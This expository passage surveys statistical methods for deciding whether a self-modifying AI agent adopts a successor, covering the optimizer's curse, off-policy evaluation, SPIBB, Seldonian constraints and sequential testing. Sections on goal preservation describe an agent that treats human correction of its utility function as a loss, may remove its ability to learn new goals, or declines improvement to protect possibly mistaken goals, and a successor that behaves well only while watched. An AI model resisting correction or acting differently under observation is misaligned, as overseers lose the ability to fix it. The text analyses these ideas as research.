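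### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

So far we have treated p and G as known. In practice the agent estimates them from test scores, often after choosing the best of several candidates, and choosing this way distorts the estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate is on average worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. This happens because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high.

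*Optimizer's curse*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes an example in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. If an agent's true success rate is 80%, its score on 100 test tasks has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The best score among three such agents will therefore average 83.4%, and the best among sixteen about 87%.

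The usual correction is to shrink each estimate towards what the agent expected before the test. Let μ be the average true effect of the changes that the proposer suggests, s the spread of those true effects, and e the typical chance error in the measurement. If both effects and errors follow bell curves and the errors are independent, then

best estimate of the gain = μ + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (measured gain − μ)

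Suppose proposed changes make the agent 2 points worse on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and testing each version on 100 tasks gives a chance error of about 6 points. A measured gain of 5 points then has a weight of 9/(9 + 36), or 0.2, and the best estimate of the true gain is −2 + 0.2 × 7 = −0.6 points, so the agent should reject the change. With four times as many tasks, the error falls to about 3 points and the weight rises to 0.5. The best estimate is then a gain of 1.5 points, so the agent should accept the change.

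*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) expresses this as a required gain of −μe²/s², which is 8 points in the first case and 2 in the second. The keep-if-better rule, which sets the required gain at zero, is best only if proposals are neutral on average.

Rewrites were usually harmful in Hu and Tang's experiments, where Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 questions that the rewriting loop never used. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version in use. When the loop reused the same 16 test questions throughout a run, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on the 600 questions. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts, also overstated its gains. On a task of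 sorting bank customers' queries, its score on 16 test questions rose by 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

Better acceptance rules did not improve the results of whole runs, though. Over 32 pairs of runs with 16 questions, a gate that used shrinkage finished 2.1 points below keep-if-better, a difference that could be due to chance. Hu and Tang suggest that this may be because an incumbent adopted by luck has an inflated score on the reused questions. Later candidates have to beat that score, which makes keep-if-better stricter than it looks. The formula also covers one decision at a time and leaves out how an adoption affects later proposals. Fresh data was more useful, since scoring the first and current versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

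The assumption of bell curves is a safety concern. Hu and Tang found that a few rewrites were catastrophic, and that when extreme effects were common, the bell-curve model made measurements seem more reliable than they were. A prior built from ordinary changes can therefore give too little weight to the rare change that does great damage.

### By whose goals

Whether a change is a gain or a loss depends on the utility function used to judge it, and the change may alter that function. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways an agent could value such a change. Their example is a chess-playing agent that can replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum of 1. Suppose the agent now averages 0.6 per move by its current function, and would average 0.1 by that function after the switch because it would no longer try to win. If each future move counts for 90% as much as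 the one before, keeping the current function is worth 6 in total, while switching is worth 10 by the new function and 1 by the current one.

| Type of agent | Scores the future by | Foresees its changed behaviour? | Value of staying | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | no | 6 | 6 |
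| Realistic | its current utility function | yes | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent switches. The ignorant agent has the right goal but assumes it will keep playing as before, so it has no preference and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues proved this type harmless, but their proof assumes the agent knows what each modification will do, which a real agent can only estimate.

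A realistic agent protects whatever goals it has, including mistaken ones. Suppose its designers gave too little weight to unauthorised actions and now want to increase it. The agent counts the correction as a loss, because its successor would reject candidates that the agent now values. For the same reason, it may remove its ability to learn new goals, or stop exploring when exploration lowers its expected score. An expected-value gate should therefore not use the agent's own utility function to decide whether people may correct that function.

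The weights also determine how well the rule protects safety. Subtracting the rate of unauthorised actions from the rate of solved tasks gave the incumbent a score of 79 and the less safe candidate 80. If an unauthorised action counts as much as ten solved tasks, the scores become 70 and 35, and the gate rejects the candidate. Someone has to choose the weight, and a supporter of expected value can say that the first choice was wrong. But with any finite weight, a large enough gain in solved tasks will outweigh the penalty.

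### Trusting a successor's judgement

An agent evaluating a successor has to estimate how good the successor's decisions will be, usually without knowing what they are. Löb's theorem makes this hard for an agent that requires proof. An agent that uses probabilities can instead ask whether the successor's opinions are worth following.

One answer is the *reflection principle*, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 for a person's own later opinions. Applied to a successor, it states:

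current probability of A, given that the successor's probability of A will be r = r

An agent that expects its successor to be 90% sure of something should be 90% sure of it now. Simon Huttegger and others have used this principle to define when a change of opinion counts as genuine learning. The principle fails when the agent expects the change to go wrong. If training on corrupted logs would leave the successor 99% sure that every payment is authorised, the current agent has no reason to be 99% sure now.

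*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that Reflection can also fail for a good successor, if that successor is unsure whether its own opinions are the right ones. In one of the paper's examples, adapted here to payments, the incumbent gives a payment a 50% chance of being authorised. If the payment is authorised, the successor would be 90% sure that it is. If it is not, the successor would be 80% sure that it is not. An incumbent that learns the successor is 90% sure the payment is authorised can therefore work out that it is, so its own probability should go to 100%, not 90%. Reflection fails, but the incumbent would still do well to let the successor decide. If an authorised payment gains 1 and an unauthorised one loses 4, the incumbent would make no payment and gain nothing. The successor would pay only when the payment was authorised, for an average gain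 of 0.5.

Dorst and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition, *total trust*. For every quantity X and every number t:

current estimate of X, given that the successor's estimate of X is at least t ≥ t

They prove that an agent meets this condition exactly when, for every possible decision, it expects to do at least as well using the successor's probabilities as using its own. Trusting the successor on yes-or-no claims is not enough. They construct a case in which an agent does so but would still lose 0.26 on average by using the successor's probabilities to decide on a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13.

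An agent can also limit its trust to certain questions. *Local Trust* describes an adviser who is somewhat overconfident when 75% sure, but whose decisions are still better than one's own whatever the stakes. An incumbent might trust a successor to fix code but still approve payments itself.

When the adviser is a new AI system, the theorem assumes that this successor will use its better beliefs to serve the incumbent's goals, because it scores decisions by the incumbent's utility. A successor with different goals could meet the condition on beliefs and still make choices that the incumbent would regret.

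Demski and colleagues define trust more directly, saying that one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other when given the chance. By this definition, an agent can distrust even a later self with the same goals. Suppose an agent has to press a button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the chance that its other self will press green is below one in three, red is the better choice, and it may end up with only $5. The agent would gain by modifying itself to always press green. Demski and colleagues' tiling theorem therefore covers only agents that face no such coordination problem.

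Christiano looks to experience for a more practical basis for trust. People trust their own judgement because it has usually been right, and they treat the views of wise colleagues as strong evidence, though new facts can outweigh it. An agent could treat its successor in the same way and watch it at work. This is less convincing if the successor behaves well only while watched, but Christiano thinks a bug is unlikely to leave a program working almost as intended while subtly changing its goals and making it hide the change.

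### Declining to improve

An agent that follows the expected-value rule may have to reject every major improvement if it cannot ensure that its successor will share its goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this is the likely outcome for capable AI systems, because a more capable successor with different goals would threaten the original system, just as it would threaten people. Salib disputes the usual view that such systems will improve themselves because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

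Copying the goal into the successor may not help. Training can produce a goal that only resembles the one the designers specified. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it collected far more of them than it could use. An AI rewarded for making paper clips might likewise come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might find casting more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original would see it as a failure because it didn't value bending metal.

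Salib argues that whether an AI system holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself and aligning a successor. If it can align successors before it recognises the danger, it never has a reason to pause. Salib expects recognition to come first and alignment last, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve AI and nobody has solved alignment. Progress would then level off near human ability if the decision were up to the AI systems.

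Several replies weaken the prediction. Some improvements hardly touch an agent's goals, such as faster hardware, better tools or more copies. Salib accepts that hardware is relatively safe, although a very large increase in speed might change an agent's priorities, and argues that copies would compete if each one valued only its own output. Refusing may also be costly. If rivals or developers are likely to replace the agent anyway, at an expected loss of D, the threshold becomes

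p > (L − D) / (L + G)

With L = 99G and D = 50G, the agent should adopt at any p above 0.49, rather than the 0.99 it needed before. Salib suggests that AI systems could avoid such a race by showing one another their code, or because there would be few of them. But one agent going ahead is enough to start a race. If each of 100 agents has an independent 2% chance of wrongly judging its successor safe, there is an 87% chance that at least one proceeds.

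*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the usual view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways people would like. Even if Salib is right, the agent's caution protects its own goals, so an agent with harmful goals loses its reason to hold back once it learns to pass them on reliably. Salib's argument also doesn't apply to systems that have no model of their own goals. People could use such systems to improve AI, and the systems would have no reason to refuse.

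## Testing a new policy on records of the old one

An agent that decides by expected value has to estimate how well a candidate would perform. The direct way is to let the candidate act, but a dangerous candidate would do harm during the test. The incumbent has usually left many records of the situations it faced, what it did and what happened. *Safe policy improvement* methods use these records to judge a candidate before it acts. A *policy* here means the agent's probability of taking each action in each situation. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to compute a lower confidence bound on one policy's average score from records of other policies. Earlier methods gave estimates with no measure of their accuracy.

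### Reweighting the records

The records show what happened when the incumbent chose the actions, and the candidate would choose differently. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by counting a record more heavily if the candidate is more likely than the incumbent to act that way:

weight = candidate's probability of the recorded action / incumbent's probability of it

estimated score = average of (weight × recorded score)

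For example, an agent might start each task either by answering from memory or by searching for information. The incumbent searches on 20% of tasks and the candidate would search on 60%. A thousand records of the incumbent then give:

| First move | Records | Solved | Incumbent's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 800 | 620 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 310 |
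| Search | 200 | 180 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 540 |

The incumbent solved 800 tasks, or 80%. The weighted successes add up to 850, so the candidate's estimated success rate is 85%, although the candidate has not attempted any tasks.

This estimate is less precise than a direct test because it relies heavily on 200 records that each count three times. Its standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 1.1 points if the candidate had attempted 1,000 tasks itself. Matching that precision would take about eight times as many records. An ordinary 95% lower bound is 79.7%, just below the incumbent's 80%, so a gate using it would reject the candidate. With 2,000 records and the same proportions, the bound would be 81.2%.

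The estimate is much less precise on tasks with many steps, because a record's weight is the product of the weights at each step. On a task with ten choices like this one, the candidate would typically search six times. A record with six searches has a weight of 46, but the incumbent produces one only about once in 180 runs, so the estimate depends on a few unusual records. The average squared weight, which largely determines the variance, is 2 for one choice and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for ten. The standard error from 1,000 records is then around 90 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and bringing it back to 3.2 points would take roughly 800,000 records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) names this exponential growth as a drawback of importance weighting.

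A candidate closer to the incumbent is much easier to evaluate. If it searched on 30% of occasions instead of 60%, the average squared weight over ten choices would be only 1.8. But the possible gain is smaller. In the one-choice example, that candidate would solve 81.25% of tasks, a gain of 1.25 points instead of 5.

### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a gate from this kind of bound. It works as follows:

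1. Put a fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate, preferring the best among those likely to pass the test.
3. Weight the test records and compute a lower bound on the candidate's score that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the baseline, usually the incumbent's score. Otherwise return "no solution found", and the incumbent stays in use.

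The split reserves the test records as certification data, which the search for a candidate policy cannot use. If the search tried just two bad policies on these records, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance of returning a bad policy could be as high as 10%.

The paper compares three ways of computing the bound. A concentration inequality, which assumes only that the scores have known limits, is always valid but very conservative. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted scores follows a bell curve. The bootstrap estimates the spread of that average by resampling the records many times. The last two methods need less data, but their error rates can exceed δ.

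On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill, an improvement could be accepted after 900 recorded runs using the concentration inequality. Limiting how far the candidate could move from the incumbent, with the limit chosen by cross-validation, reduced this to 400. Across the experiments, as few as 50 runs were enough with the bootstrap. In the repeated version of the procedure, fewer than 0.6% of the policies declared safe on Mountain Car were worse than the baseline, while the permitted rate was 5%. There were no such errors in a small grid world or in an advertising task built from a large company's data.

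These experiments used the incumbent's estimated score as the baseline without accounting for its chance error, which is about 1.3 points in the search example. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) describes a driving agent that makes the same kind of comparison, and each policy it accepts becomes the next baseline. If the incumbent's estimate is too low by chance, new policies pass this kind of test too easily.

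The guarantee also covers only one round. Over k rounds, the chance of at least one bad acceptance is bounded only by kδ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) explains this in correcting the original figure of 2δ. Reusing test records in later rounds weakens the guarantee further.

### Copying the incumbent where records are scarce

High-confidence policy improvement accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole, which wastes information if the records are plentiful in some situations and scarce in others. Laroche and colleagues' method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), builds a candidate that differs from the incumbent only where there is enough data.

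The method counts how often the incumbent took each action in each situation. If the count is below a threshold N, the candidate must take that action with exactly the incumbent's probability. The candidate can redistribute the remaining probability among the other actions.

For example, 100 records of one situation might show that the incumbent asked the user 65 times, relied on a saved permission 30 times and referred the case to a manager 5 times. With N = 10, the candidate must still refer 5% of such cases to a manager. In the other 95%, it can take whichever of the two common actions has the better estimated long-term result.

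Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true score is no more than ζ below the incumbent's, where

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)] − estimated gain

Here V is the largest possible total score, S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, and the discount γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Raising N shrinks the first term but leaves fewer places to improve, which reduces the estimated gain. At a very high N, the candidate is a copy of the incumbent. At N = 0, the method becomes ordinary learning from records, which may favor an action because it happened to work once.

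The formula guarantees very little at practical thresholds. One of the paper's experiments uses a grid of 25 squares with four actions, γ = 0.95 and a maximum score of 1. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is about 128, so the theorem's limit on the loss is far larger than any possible loss. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require an N of about 33 million. The case for using SPIBB therefore depends mainly on its experimental results.

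In the grid experiment, the incumbent scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6, and the researchers repeated the procedure on 100,000 randomly generated sets of records. Ordinary learning improved the average score but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large sets, because some actions appeared only once or twice. One variant of SPIBB can make rarely recorded actions less likely, but never more likely. Its average score over its worst 1% of runs was still higher than the incumbent's score. It was usually safer than the version with a safety proof, although it has no such proof itself.

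SPIBB was most useful when the old policy was good. On random problems with a very good old policy, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. When the old policy was poor, ordinary learning was also safe, and it improved faster on small sets of records.

SPIBB can handle situations that never repeat exactly by replacing counts with a measure of how many similar situations are in the records. In tests on a simulated helicopter, ordinary deep reinforcement learning did worse than the old policy on average. SPIBB did better than the old policy on average with any threshold from 1 upwards, and also in the worst 10% of runs with thresholds of 8 or more. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) chose a threshold of 10 for its own experiments as the best compromise. A language-model agent would need a measure of similarity between conversations,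 and a poor measure could treat a dangerous request as a familiar one.

### Comparing both versions in the same possible world

Another way to deal with scarce records is to consider every world consistent with them. The agent builds a model of how its actions affect its surroundings and bounds the model's possible error. A simple, cautious rule would accept the new policy only if its score in the worst of these worlds exceeded the old policy's score in the best one.

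*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) shows why the simple gate is too strict. In one of its examples, an uncertain event affects both policies equally. The candidate scores 11 and the incumbent 10 if the event goes well, and they score −9 and −10 if it goes badly. The gate compares the candidate's worst score, −9, with the incumbent's best, 10, and rejects the candidate even though it is better by 1 in either case.

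Petrik and colleagues instead choose the policy with the largest guaranteed gain:

choose the policy that maximises the minimum, over all possible worlds, of (candidate's score − incumbent's score)

Keeping the incumbent always gives a gain of zero, so the chosen policy can't be worse than the incumbent as long as the true world is among those considered. The best policy may choose actions at random. In another of the paper's examples, one action gains 1 in the first of two possible worlds and nothing in the second, and the other action does the reverse. Choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an average gain of 0.5, which neither action can guarantee alone.

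The exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut that treats the effects of the incumbent's actions as known exactly. In their tests, the shortcut improved on the incumbent even when the model had large errors. Laroche and colleagues object that if the incumbent takes each available action at least some of the time, the shortcut treats the effects of every action as known and reduces to ordinary learning. SPIBB avoids the exact calculation by using counts, but it can miss improvements that the exact method would find.

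### A separate limit on each harm

All these methods can protect a single score, but a single score can hide a loss of safety. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose that users set a separate limit on each harm they want to prevent. They call algorithms that respect such limits *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. For each harm i, the user provides a measure gᵢ, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and an allowed probability δᵢ. The algorithm must satisfy

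probability that gᵢ(returned solution) ≤ 0 is at least 1 − δᵢ

One limit might be that the candidate's rate of unauthorised actions is no higher than 1.5%. Another might be that its rate of leaking private data is no higher than the incumbent's. The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate and another part to test it against every limit. If the candidate fails any test, the algorithm returns "no solution found". The limits cover only harms that someone thought to define.

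Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A policy set the insulin dose before each meal, with the limit that a new policy must not make low blood sugar more common. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never adopted a policy that broke this limit, and it could improve on the original policy with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that broke the limit, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar.

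The approach also works for predictions. The researchers predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exam results. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian methods kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, a limit guaranteed with approximately 95% confidence.

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) combines separate limits for each objective with baseline bootstrapping. The user chooses each objective's weight in the search for improvements, but the new policy must do about as well as the incumbent on every objective. The method allows small changes to rare actions within a limit that depends on their uncertainty, which is a softer rule than a count threshold. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, maximising the weighted sum alone often made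 one objective worse, however much data was available. Multi-objective SPIBB and a version based on importance weighting both kept such failures below the allowed 10%.

The importance-weighting version divides δ among the objectives, so ten objectives with δ = 0.1 get 0.01 each. This is stricter than necessary for a gate that tests one fixed candidate and requires it to pass every limit. A candidate that breaks a limit can get through only by wrongly passing the test for that limit, so each test could use the full δ.

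Satija and colleagues also used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Their objectives were survival and avoiding treatments that clinicians had rarely given. A policy trained only for survival recommended vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in 562 of the 722 patient states where clinicians usually gave none. A multi-objective SPIBB policy did so in 93. Much of that difference may come from giving the two objectives equal weight, since an ordinary policy with the same weights also met both limits.

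The effect of the limits is clearer when only survival has weight. The ordinary policy then raised the score for rare treatments, where lower is better, from 13.6 to 27.6, while the limited policy lowered it slightly to 13.4. The estimated survival score rose from 64.8 to 66.1 with the limits and to 97.7 without them, but part of the larger gain may not be real, since the estimate depends on treatments with few records.

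### Applications to language models

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) in turn, so a single answer involves a long series of choices. If the average squared weight were only 1.01 per token, it would be about 145 for a 500-token answer and about 440 million for a 2,000-token answer. Treating the whole answer as one action doesn't help, because its probability is still the product of the token probabilities.

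In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) avoid importance weighting by running the candidate on stored prompts. They train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, using people's judgements of pairs of answers. They then train a candidate under a deliberately strict harm limit and run it on prompts they had set aside. If an upper confidence bound on its average harm score is within the limit, they accept the candidate. This is practical when the candidate only writes text that no user sees, but an agent that makes payments would need a simulated environment.

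The researchers ran this method 30 times with a small Qwen model and δ = 0.1, and it never returned a model that broke the limit. With no failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the test catches unsafe ones. The guarantee covers the average score from the harm model, so a candidate could pass while giving a few very harmful answers, or harmful answers that the harm model fails to recognise.

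Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, return to the incumbent's records but don't treat the decision as all or nothing. Their method blends the two policies by limiting how much more likely an action can become:

blended probability ∝ the smaller of (candidate's probability) and (β × incumbent's probability)

In the search example, the incumbent searches with probability 0.2 and the candidate with probability 0.6. If β = 1.5, the limit for searching is 0.3, while answering from memory stays at 0.4. After rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, the blended policy searches 43% of the time. The method starts with a small β and raises it until the harm estimated from the weighted records, plus an allowance for an unseen bad case, exceeds the chosen limit. It then uses the last β that stayed within the limit.

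This works only if the incumbent already meets the limit, so it can't be used to force a repair by setting a stricter limit. The guarantee is also weaker than the one in high-confidence policy improvement. It limits harm on average over possible sets of records, with an extra allowance if one record could greatly change β. An unlucky set can therefore lead to a policy that exceeds the limit. The proof assumes exact weights, which the researchers had to approximate.

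Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that proposed sequences in an artificial version of a protein-design problem. Without control, more than 80% of proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept the infeasible share near the chosen limit, and moderate limits slightly improved the final results because the model wasted fewer attempts. These were single proposals, though, and the weights would vary much more for an agent that uses tools over many steps.

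### What the records leave out

Importance weighting cannot assess an action that the incumbent never took. If a candidate handles 10% of tasks through a payment route that doesn't appear in the records, the weights average 0.9 instead of 1. The candidate's estimated success rate then can't be much above 90%, which errs on the side of caution. But the estimated rate of harm also leaves out the new route, which is dangerous because the candidate can look safer than it is.

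A gate can fix this by estimating the rate of tasks completed without harm and requiring the lower bound on that rate to be high enough. Missing actions then count as harmful, and the candidate fails any limit on harm stricter than about 10%. Rescaling the weights to average 1, a common way to reduce variance, would remove this protection. Thomas and colleagues use rescaled weights to rank candidates but not to test whether they are safe.

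The gate also needs the incumbent's probability for each recorded action, but many systems store only the action. A wrong probability can badly distort the result. If the incumbent searched on 30% of tasks but the gate used 20%, the candidate's estimated success rate would be 108%. Checking that the weights average about 1 would reveal this error, but not every error produces a rate that is obviously impossible. Satija and colleagues cite a proof that SPIBB can use estimated probabilities instead. If the incumbent always takes the same action in a given situation, even perfect logs provide no information about the alternatives.

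All these guarantees assume that future tasks resemble recorded ones and that actions have the same effects as before. If either assumption fails, more records don't help. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, making rare prompts common. A candidate's own behaviour could also cause such a change, for example if attackers learn that it approves a certain kind of request.

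These limitations matter most for candidates with new abilities. SPIBB copies the incumbent's probability of using a new tool, which is zero, so the candidate can never use it. A more capable model may write solutions that the incumbent would almost never have produced, so the records would contain almost no evidence about them. Old records are much better suited to evaluating changes in when or how often an agent uses its existing options, such as searching or asking for permission. To evaluate a new ability, the gate has to let the candidate use it, either in a simulation or on fresh tasks alongside the incumbent.

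## Testing old and new side by side, with early stopping

A gate that runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same fresh tasks needs a rule for how many tasks to run and how large a difference to require. It also needs a setting where the candidate's mistakes do no harm.

### Keeping a change if the score rose

The common keep-if-better rule is cheap and simple, but it treats any rise in the test score as real.

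Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, but the two get different results on about 15 of every 100 tasks. On a 100-task test, the candidate will score higher about 45% of the time, and the gate will accept it. A candidate that is truly 2 points worse will score higher about 26% of the time. Using 1,000 tasks cuts that 26% to about 5%, but an equally good candidate will still score higher almost half the time. Accepting an equally good candidate doesn't lower the score, but it may change behaviour that the test doesn't measure.

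An agent may apply this rule hundreds of times to the same few tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares such an agent to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one data set and keeps whatever reaches significance.

### Counting only the tasks where the versions differ

When both versions get the same tasks, neither can score higher just by drawing an easier set. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a gate that also matches the random seeds, so that some of the random variation is the same for both.

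In the running example, the incumbent solves 80% of tasks and the candidate 85%. Out of 100 tasks, the results might be:

| | Incumbent succeeds | Incumbent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate succeeds | 75 | 10 |
| Candidate fails | 5 | 10 |

The 85 tasks on which the versions agree provide no evidence about which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 15, of which the candidate won 10 and lost 5. If the candidate were no better than the incumbent, it would have at most an even chance of winning each one, and at most a 15% chance of winning ten or more. A gate that allows a 5% chance of false acceptance would therefore reject this result. Five wins and no losses would be the same net gain, but the gate would accept it, because a candidate no better than the incumbent would have at most a 3% chance of winning all five.

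A large-sample version of this test needs about 360 tasks to have an 80% chance of accepting the 85% candidate. Testing the two versions on separate tasks would take about 710 tasks for each. If the models' answers vary between attempts, the gate can reduce the noise further by averaging several attempts at each task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* estimates that on a set of 164 programming problems, a paired comparison of two typical models can detect a difference as small as 8 points, or 2 to 4 points with averaging.

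The confidence bound from Wu and colleagues also uses paired tasks, but it needs many more because it has to allow for versions that disagree on every task. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 tasks, it subtracts 7.7 points from the measured gain, so the gate rejects a gain of 5 points. Accepting that gain would take about 2,400 tasks. In return, the bound holds for any number of tasks and works when tasks give partial credit.

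A gate can count a loss more heavily than a win. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose a weight λ for each loss, and the candidate must show that it wins more than λ/(1 + λ) of the differing tasks. With λ = 2, it must win more than two-thirds. The 85% candidate wins exactly two-thirds, so it does not count as an improvement by this standard. The gate also limits the share of previously solved tasks that a change may break. The 85% candidate breaks 5 of 80, or about 6%, so a 5% limit would also rule it out.

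These tests count only solved tasks, so unauthorised actions still need a separate test.

### Why repeated checking breaks the test

The tests so far assume that the gate fixes the number of tasks in advance. A single task can take an agent hours, so checking the results after every batch and stopping as soon as they are significant would save time. But each extra check makes it more likely that a useless candidate passes by luck, because its results have to reach significance only once.

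In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated how repeated checks raise the chance of a false positive when two treatments are equally good and researchers test for a difference in either direction at the 5% level each time. The chance of at least one false positive is 14% with five equally spaced checks, 19% with ten, and 37% with 100. If the checks never stop, a false positive is certain.

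Pocock's remedy is to set a stricter significance level for each check, about 1% if there are ten checks. In one lymphoma trial, 31 of 59 patients responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to another. That difference would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test, but the trial had five planned checks, so the required level was 1.58% and the result was not significant.

These designs require the maximum number of checks to be fixed in advance. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) recommends them for companies testing new product features, because product teams need a decision by a definite date. The same designs would also suit a gate with a limited supply of fresh tasks.

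### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a test that allows a check after every result. The gate compares two hypotheses about the differing tasks, for example that the candidate wins half of them and that it wins two-thirds. It then keeps a running ratio of how probable the results are under the second hypothesis to how probable they are under the first:

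1. Start the ratio at 1.
2. After a win, multiply it by (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3.
3. After a loss, multiply it by (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3.
4. Accept the candidate if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, and reject it if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). Otherwise, run another task.

α is the allowed chance of accepting a candidate that wins only half the differing tasks, and β is the allowed chance of rejecting one that wins two-thirds. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the gate accepts at 16 and rejects at 0.21. By Wald's approximation, it would need an average of about 225 tasks to judge the 85% candidate, compared with 360 for the fixed-sample test. If the candidate were no better than the incumbent but the two versions still differed on 15% of tasks, the average would be about 150.

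Wald designed a version of the test for factories comparing two manufacturing processes. Win-Vector's *Sequential Analysis* (2015) explains that an inspector discards every pair whose two results match and plots the rest on a chart until the path crosses one of two parallel lines. The developers of the chess program Stockfish use a generalised form of the test to judge changes to it. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* reports that analysing games in pairs, with five possible results per pair, substantially reduces the amount of testing needed.

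Wald's test requires testing to stop as soon as the ratio crosses either line. If someone keeps testing a candidate after the ratio has fallen below 0.21, the chance of a false acceptance can rise above 5%, though not above 1/16, or 6.25%. If testing may continue or stop for any reason, the upper line has to be raised from 16 to 20 to keep that chance at or below 5%.

### Testing by betting

That freedom is the main advantage of an *e-process*. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) describe it as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with 1 unit and, before each result, bets part of their current wealth on the candidate, at odds that would be fair if the candidate were no better than the incumbent. The more their wealth grows, the stronger the evidence that the candidate is better.

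The threshold of 20 comes from a simple argument. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, no strategy for betting or stopping can make a profit on average. Imagine many gamblers who each start with 1 unit and stop if they ever reach 20. If more than 5% of them reached 20, their money alone would average more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit per gambler, so the group as a whole would have made a profit. Therefore at most 5% can reach 20, however long they play. The general rule is called Ville's inequality:

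probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

PACE, the gate that ZayxShawn proposes, bets half its wealth on each task where the old and new versions get different results. A win for the new version multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss halves it. After ten wins and two losses, the wealth is 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5² = 14.4, which is too low to accept the new version, so testing continues. If the new version wins the next such task, the wealth rises to 21.6 and the gate can accept the new version immediately, without correcting for the earlier checks.

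The gate needs more wins than a test with one planned check:

| Losses so far | Wins needed with one planned check | Wins needed with a bet of one half | Wins needed with a bet of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| 10 | 20 | 25 | 25 |

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey where the true effect was zero and tested for an effect after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. An ordinary test produced far too many false positives, while a test designed for continuous checking kept the false positive rate below 5%.

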